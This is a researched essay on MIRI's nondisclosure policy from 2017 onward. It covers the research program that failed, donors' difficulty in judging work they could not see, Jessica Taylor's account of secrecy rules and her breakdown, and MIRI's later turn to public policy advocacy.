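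Soares didn't say why he didn't use the word "infohazard". He probably knew it, since Taylor remembered him using it often at MIRI, and he wrote freely about type theory, reflective oracles and the Löbian obstacle, so he wasn't avoiding jargon. He may have thought the word too vague or too closely associated with the basilisk. The commenters on Bensinger's post didn't use it either, although Manheim's remark about giving attackers ideas closely matches what Bostrom called an attention hazard.

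A simpler explanation is that the argument grew out of MIRI's earlier concerns. In 2010 Yudkowsky worried that insights into intelligence would reach people who would build AI carelessly, and in 2011 the staff gave Karnofsky a similar reason for withholding some of what they knew. Soares added the two analogies and the claim that secrecy helps people think.

The company Conjecture made almost the same argument but centered it on the word "infohazard". It wrote in its *Internal Infohazard Policy* that insights into making AI more powerful can arise during alignment research, and it called such insights infohazards. Staff had to mark every internal project as secret, private or public. They could discuss a secret project only with selected individuals and a private one only with selected groups.

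## What did nondisclosure do to MIRI's research and standing?

The research program that MIRI most wanted to keep private had largely failed by the end of 2020, two years after Soares announced the nondisclosure policy. MIRI didn't blame secrecy, and outsiders know too little about the work to say whether openness would have helped it succeed. The institute kept raising money and hiring. But the policy made its research much harder to judge, and one former employee says an earlier version of the policy contributed to her mental breakdown.

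### The end of the 2017 program

In December 2019 MIRI felt it was making "steady progress" on the program but was disappointed with the concrete results. A year later, in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy*, Soares wrote that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in the program to keep it as their main work.

Soares wasn't sure why it had failed. He thought the team might have carried out the idea badly, the problem might be too hard, or the theory might be wrong. Publishing the work might have helped outside critics find a flaw in the theory or outside engineers improve the execution, but it wouldn't have made the problem itself easier.

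They lost hope partly because they were moving too slowly, given how soon they thought AGI might arrive. In 2018 Soares had expected secrecy to speed up the research. The slow progress is only weak evidence against that forecast, since the work might have gone even more slowly in public.

Some people at MIRI still believed in the underlying theory, and a few tried to rescue the project. Others turned to new experiments or left. MIRI continued to support the 2017 research on a smaller scale in 2021 and 2022.

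The update reported the failure but didn't describe any of the program's algorithms or experiments, so researchers elsewhere couldn't learn which approaches to avoid. Someone who later discussed MIRI's record online knew only that the private work had "involved Haskell programmers" and thought it might have resembled the institute's older work in logic.

The update also gives a reason to doubt some of Soares's evidence for closed research rooms. During the pandemic, many of MIRI's researchers lived and worked together in quiet rural areas and found the benefits surprisingly large. MIRI compared this to the unusually productive conversations at small research retreats. It supposed that much of a retreat's energy came from its novelty and fixed length, though it suspected that something else helped too. An open retreat would also be novel and have a fixed length. Researchers also said they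 were getting feedback faster in their new surroundings. The biggest change of course that followed was the decision to move away from the 2017 program.

### What outsiders could judge

MIRI continued to publish some research. In 2020 Scott Garrabrant presented Cartesian frames, a way of describing an agent without assuming a fixed boundary between it and the world. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel developed infra-Bayesianism, a theory of reasoning when the truth may not be among the hypotheses a reasoner can consider. Evan Hubinger compared 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI. Readers could assess this work, but MIRI warned that its public work was "unrepresentative" of its research as a whole.

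Kosoy thought it was fair to judge a group by its public output alone. She didn't think secrecy should disqualify a group, because donors already accept that some of their money goes to things with no direct benefit, such as management. Her approach works if the public output is good enough to justify the whole budget, but it doesn't show whether the private part is worth continuing.

Outsiders couldn't offer much useful criticism of that part either. In a comment on the announcement that Bensinger had posted on LessWrong in 2018, Charlie Steiner tried to guess what an alternative to gradient descent might look like. He doubted that any system could recognize cats without being very complicated, but suggested that it might consist of reusable parts, each small enough for a person to understand, with few connections between them. MIRI might have wanted to hear this kind of technical objection,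 but Steiner had to make it without knowing whether it applied.

One LessWrong member thought nondisclosure had made little difference to the feedback MIRI received, recalling that most academics and companies had ignored its work when it was open. A few people outside the institute, including Paul Christiano and Wei Dai, had engaged with the work, but they mostly said they didn't see why it would succeed. The member also recalled that hardly anyone read or built on the many formal papers MIRI had prepared for the 2015 conference in Puerto Rico.

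There is slightly better evidence that nondisclosure hurt MIRI in philosophy. In 2019 two academic philosophers criticized functional decision theory, a successor to Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory. A finance professional who reviewed AI safety groups for donors every year thought their objections were mostly mistaken. But he accepted their complaint that MIRI's researchers had misunderstood the academic work they were attacking, and he thought secrecy had probably deepened MIRI's isolation from academic philosophy. MIRI replied that the *Journal of Philosophy* had recently accepted one of its papers on the subject.

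Hiring suffered less than Soares had feared. At the end of 2017, MIRI hoped to add around ten researchers in two years. It had added eight by the end of 2019, and a ninth was due in February 2020, which would bring the research team to 20. These figures leave out any good candidates who never applied because they couldn't see the work.

### Paying for invisible research

The reviewer had donated to MIRI for many years because he thought its work was groundbreaking and that nobody else would do it. He stopped in 2018, writing that he couldn't donate "in good faith" given the lack of disclosure. He added that MIRI already had large reserves and a bigger budget than almost any similar group.

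He found the decision awkward. He accepted that some safety research might be too dangerous to publish, and he didn't want charities to reveal hazardous ideas to attract donations. But a group might also publish nothing because it had nothing worth publishing, because its members enjoyed feeling they had exciting secrets, or because it was doing something wrong. A donor who paid for secret research on trust couldn't tell which of these reasons applied.

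He considered having large donors read the private work and vouch for it to everyone else. He wrote that if MIRI was already doing this, it was keeping that secret from him too. He also wondered whether employees might expose any wrongdoing without leaking dangerous ideas. They would need to know enough about their colleagues' work to notice it.

His view hadn't changed much by the next year. A LessWrong member teased him for worrying both that MIRI might have no good research and that it was hiding the best research in the field. But the two worries are compatible, because a donor who can't see the work has to allow for either possibility.

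The same member trusted MIRI not to abuse its secrecy, but dreaded supporting it for about five years and then hearing that its leaders had slowly realized the research was "doomed". MIRI's annual reports made such a surprise less likely, and the member took some comfort in the latest one having been fairly negative. A year later MIRI admitted that the program had largely failed. The reports therefore gave donors some warning, but only because MIRI chose to be frank.

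The reviewer had found MIRI hard to assess even before the 2018 announcement. In 2017 MIRI directed him to technical posts on its research forum as some of its main achievements. He treated them as work in progress because nobody had written them up as papers, and he warned that MIRI might produce valuable research that outsiders would find increasingly hard to follow. Some of the difficulty later blamed on secrecy probably came from MIRI's dislike of writing papers.

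Large funders evidently had fewer reservations. MIRI's spending rose from $3.75 million in 2018 to $6 million in 2019, and it expected to spend slightly more than $7.4 million in 2020. By December 2020 it had received $4.38 million that year from Open Philanthropy, a major grantmaker in AI safety, $903,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and about $1.1 million from everyone else. Open Philanthropy provided more than two thirds of the total. MIRI held no formal fundraiser that winter because it already had strong support and preferred to wait until it had firmer plans to present to donors.

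Open Philanthropy's earlier support had depended on research it could read. One of its staff put the chance that MIRI's theoretical program would prove very helpful at only about 10 percent. But another evaluator was impressed by the published paper on logical induction, and largely for that reason Open Philanthropy granted MIRI $3.75 million over three years in 2017, or $1.25 million a year. The 2020 figure was about three and a half times that annual amount. Soares had expected secrecy to make fundraising harder, and it did so with small donors like the reviewer, but MIRI could afford to lose them. Its reputation from its public years may have helped, but a new group with no published record could hardly have counted on the same treatment.

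### Taylor's account of 2017

Jessica Taylor, who later criticized the word "infohazard", was a researcher at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, so she saw the policy begin but left before Soares announced the 2018 version. In *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021), she wrote that MIRI became "very secretive about research" after its leaders began to expect AGI sooner. (CFAR is the Center for Applied Rationality.)

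According to Taylor, MIRI told its researchers not to ask each other what they were working on, because someone with a secret project might have to admit that it existed. Instead, they were supposed to describe their work to an executive, whom she later identified as Soares, and he would connect people with similar projects. She learned almost nothing about the secret projects.

Taylor also wanted to publish a blog post estimating when AGI would arrive. People discouraged her because they thought serious public discussion of the question among rationalists would bring AGI sooner. She didn't think AGI was so close. She says others tried hard to convince her that it was, and that she was endangering the world by talking openly about AI, even in general terms. She later published similar forecasts elsewhere and invited readers to decide for themselves how dangerous the forecasts were.

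Her second essay, *Occupational Infohazards* (2021), describes how people used the word "infohazard". MIRI's leaders were studying mathematical models of agents that commit themselves in advance and extort one another. Taylor says they regarded the details as an infohazard, and she compares this to Yudkowsky's reaction to Roko's basilisk. If she is right, the fear of blackmail behind the 2010 deletion also influenced what MIRI kept secret seven years later. Soares's announcement raised a different worry, that alignment ideas might help people build more powerful AI.

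Taylor also encountered the word "infohazard" outside MIRI. Ziz LaSota, who later became the central figure of the Zizians, made Taylor promise secrecy before telling her about a death that supposedly involved an infohazard. Taylor told a friend, then decided she shouldn't have and asked the friend not to repeat it. Years later, she concluded that the concept had been helping to hide how someone had died. By then, LaSota had published the supposedly hazardous idea.

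One conversation with Soares troubled Taylor in particular. She recalls him saying that the pieces needed to build AGI probably already existed and that someone only had to put them together. He wouldn't explain how, because that would be dangerous, but encouraged her to work it out herself. Taylor had a master's degree from Stanford, where she studied machine learning, and thought the task was far beyond her. She inferred that Soares was claiming to have a workable design.

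In October 2017 Taylor had a psychotic break. She spent one to two weeks in a psychiatric hospital and two weeks in a halfway house, then was severely depressed for months. She had come to believe that she could destroy everything through subtle movements of her mind. She asked whether this was surprising after people had encouraged her for more than a year to think that a blog post might destroy the world.

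Besides secrecy, Taylor mentioned psychedelic drugs, lack of sleep, disturbing books and conflicts among the people around her as causes. But she thought being unable to discuss frightening ideas had done more harm than the ideas themselves. The best example she could remember of MIRI's leaders looking after her mental health in this respect was an offer to have Anna Salamon teach her how to cope with keeping secrets. She didn't accept, partly because she didn't trust Salamon to put her interests first.

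### How others remembered it

Soares believed that Taylor was truthfully reporting what she remembered, but he thought she had misunderstood him in several places. He recalled that they had often miscommunicated before she left. For example, she wrote that he had often talked about how "we" needed a plan to save the world, perhaps by using a limited AI to design technology that could copy a human mind. Soares said that this had been his best concrete idea at the time, that he hadn't been very confident in it, and that by "we" he had meant humanity rather than MIRI. Taylor thanked him and linked to his reply from her essay. Soares's first reply didn't mention the rule against asking colleagues about their work.

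Soares also answered the second essay, although he wasn't entirely sure which conversations Taylor meant. He denied thinking it likely that the tools for AGI already existed, or that he or Taylor could have produced a workable design. He remembered her arguing that AGI wouldn't arrive in their lifetimes. In that context, asking her to think about how someone might build it could have been a way to test her confidence. Taylor added his denial to her essay but maintained that her interpretation had been reasonable. She pointed out that an unworkable design would have proved nothing about whether the pieces existed, and that sharing one would have posed little danger.

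They also disagreed about how often Soares had talked about futures worse than extinction. Taylor wrote that he had discussed "hellscapes" that an almost-aligned AI might create. Soares recalled mentioning such things only rarely and in passing, mainly when other people raised the subject. Taylor replied that he had once drawn her a graph in which a nearly aligned AI led to a worse outcome than an entirely unaligned one. Both could be right, since Taylor may have remembered remarks that Soares forgot.

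Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who had written in praise of silence, offered a different explanation in a comment on the first essay. He attributed Taylor's breakdown and several others mainly to the circle around Michael Vassar, the institute's former leader, which he said encouraged drug use and distrust of MIRI. He admitted that he didn't have hard evidence for every point. Taylor rejected his explanation, saying that she had taken psychedelics before she talked much with Vassar, and that he had given her more useful information than anyone else that year. Two other people who had experienced psychosis and knew Vassar well also said that he wasn't the main cause.

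Nobody can tell from these accounts how much MIRI's secrecy contributed to Taylor's illness. They are better evidence about the rules she worked under, and readers' main disagreement about those rules was whether they were sensible.

One reader thought it was "nuts" to keep secrets from colleagues who already understood the dangers of AI, because they would get more done if they could talk freely. Another answered that armies and intelligence agencies routinely tell people only what they need for their work. Such a rule limits the damage when somebody makes a mistake, and it doesn't imply that anyone is untrustworthy.

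A critic of MIRI's rule replied that it protected very little. It hid the fact that a particular person had a secret project, and knowing that would hardly help an outsider build AGI. MIRI could have let researchers say they were working on something secret without saying what it was. This seems better, because it would protect the ideas and still let everyone else talk normally.

A reader who had done classified work for an American company said employees there had to report mental health problems to the security office and could lose their clearance as a result, so they had good reason to hide them. Another reader suggested that an employer with dangerous secrets should give its staff a therapist they could discuss the work with. That would have been much better than the offer to help Taylor keep secrets.

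### Which mistake is harder to undo?

Taylor's strongest argument against MIRI's secrecy in *Occupational Infohazards* is that MIRI asked staff and donors to accept that its work was extraordinarily important, but withheld the evidence as too dangerous to share. They couldn't check whether it was dangerous, because the evidence of the danger was also secret. In her view, MIRI was asking people to submit to its leaders' personal authority. This argument doesn't depend on her memory of any conversation.

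She also thought MIRI gave too little weight to the benefits of publishing. She wrote that people constantly encouraged her to consider how publishing something might do harm, but not how concealing it might. A friend who visited the institute concluded that it cared less about getting a friendly AI built than about not being responsible for an unfriendly one. Taylor later said that MIRI had published much less good work since 2017, and she doubted that its private research was as good as its earlier public research. She acknowledged that disillusionment might have made her exaggerate the change.

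The case for secrecy is that MIRI can publish a private result later but can't recall one that others have read. A member of a small research team that worked with Soares some years later explained how this could make even a well-meant project harmful. The team might have only a low chance of a major success, while sharing its ideas might carry a fixed chance, assumed for the sake of argument to be 15 percent, of substantially advancing AI capabilities.

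Suppose a success would do as much good as such an advance would do harm, and call that amount 1. If the team has a 10 percent chance of success and shares its ideas, the project is worth 0.10 − 0.15 = −0.05, so the world would be better off without it. If the team keeps everything private, the project is worth 0.10. Sharing is then better only if outside feedback raises the chance of success above 25 percent, since 0.25 − 0.15 = 0.10.

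The team member noted that people can't easily tell a 10 percent chance from a 1 percent chance in such cases, so the arithmetic is little help in deciding. The team member had wanted the project to become less private as it developed, because by then the team had concrete research directions and needed comments on them. Soares trusted his own judgment more than any argument the two of them could construct, which made the question hard to discuss.

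Secrecy can also be hard to undo. The reviewer who stopped donating wrote that, as far as he knew, MIRI had never released the result it withheld in 2010, and he wondered whether everyone had forgotten about it. Publishing later depends on someone remembering the work, but staff leave, and rough notes soon mean little to anyone who didn't write them.

MIRI also had reason to set up the rules before anyone had a dangerous idea. As one commenter pointed out, a group that waits until it has a serious secret may already have shared it with too many people. By starting early, MIRI could fix problems with its policy while little depended on it. These reasons justify practicing secrecy, but not withholding nearly everything for years.

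Another LessWrong member, rk, suggested a way to limit the secrecy. If AGI will require deep new insights, researchers should be cautious about sharing work that supplies them. If developers can reach AGI with existing methods, work on making those methods safe may pose much less danger, and researchers can share it freely. rk wondered whether someone unsure which view was right could support both kinds of research. Such a rule would limit how widely MIRI shared its search for new foundations but leave most other safety research public.

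### From private research to public campaigning

In 2021, a commenter on Soares's first answer to Taylor complained that MIRI couldn't decide whether it was a research group or an advocacy group. Another replied that it was obviously a research group, since it "basically hasn't said anything for the last 4 years". When MIRI released Yudkowsky's old essay on AGI projects in May 2022, Bensinger explained that the staff were now generally trying to share more of their thinking, because they had become less confident about the best way forward.

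Malo Bourgon, who had recently become MIRI's chief executive, wrote in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024) that the institute now thought it very unlikely that alignment researchers could make progress fast enough to prevent human extinction. MIRI turned toward policy and public communication, whereas in 2018 Soares had preferred to leave outreach to other groups.

One reader of *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* on the Effective Altruism Forum had hoped for such a change and called it "humble". The reader reasoned that if nobody could speed up alignment research, people had to slow down work on capabilities. But the reader wondered whether MIRI's staff could adapt to such different work, since MIRI had presumably hired many of them for their technical knowledge and their optimism about solving alignment.

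MIRI appears never to have formally announced the end of nondisclosure. The policy matters less now that MIRI wants to persuade governments and the public, which requires explaining its reasons. It can still keep technical ideas private while arguing openly that AI is dangerous.

MIRI's new strategy extends its old worry about publication to everyone else's research. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that publishing research on more powerful and efficient AI techniques should be illegal. A draft treaty that MIRI's governance researchers released that November would limit the computing power used to train AI and restrict some research on algorithms. Keeping MIRI's research secret could not stop other people from making the same discoveries. A treaty might, if enough countries enforced it, but it would need public rules about which research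 is too dangerous, a judgment MIRI had left to its own staff.

MIRI's years of private work still leave donors with little to judge it by. In the comments on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, one person asked why a rational funder should choose MIRI over other organizations, and hoped for concrete answers. An employee replied but stressed that this was a personal opinion, not MIRI's position.
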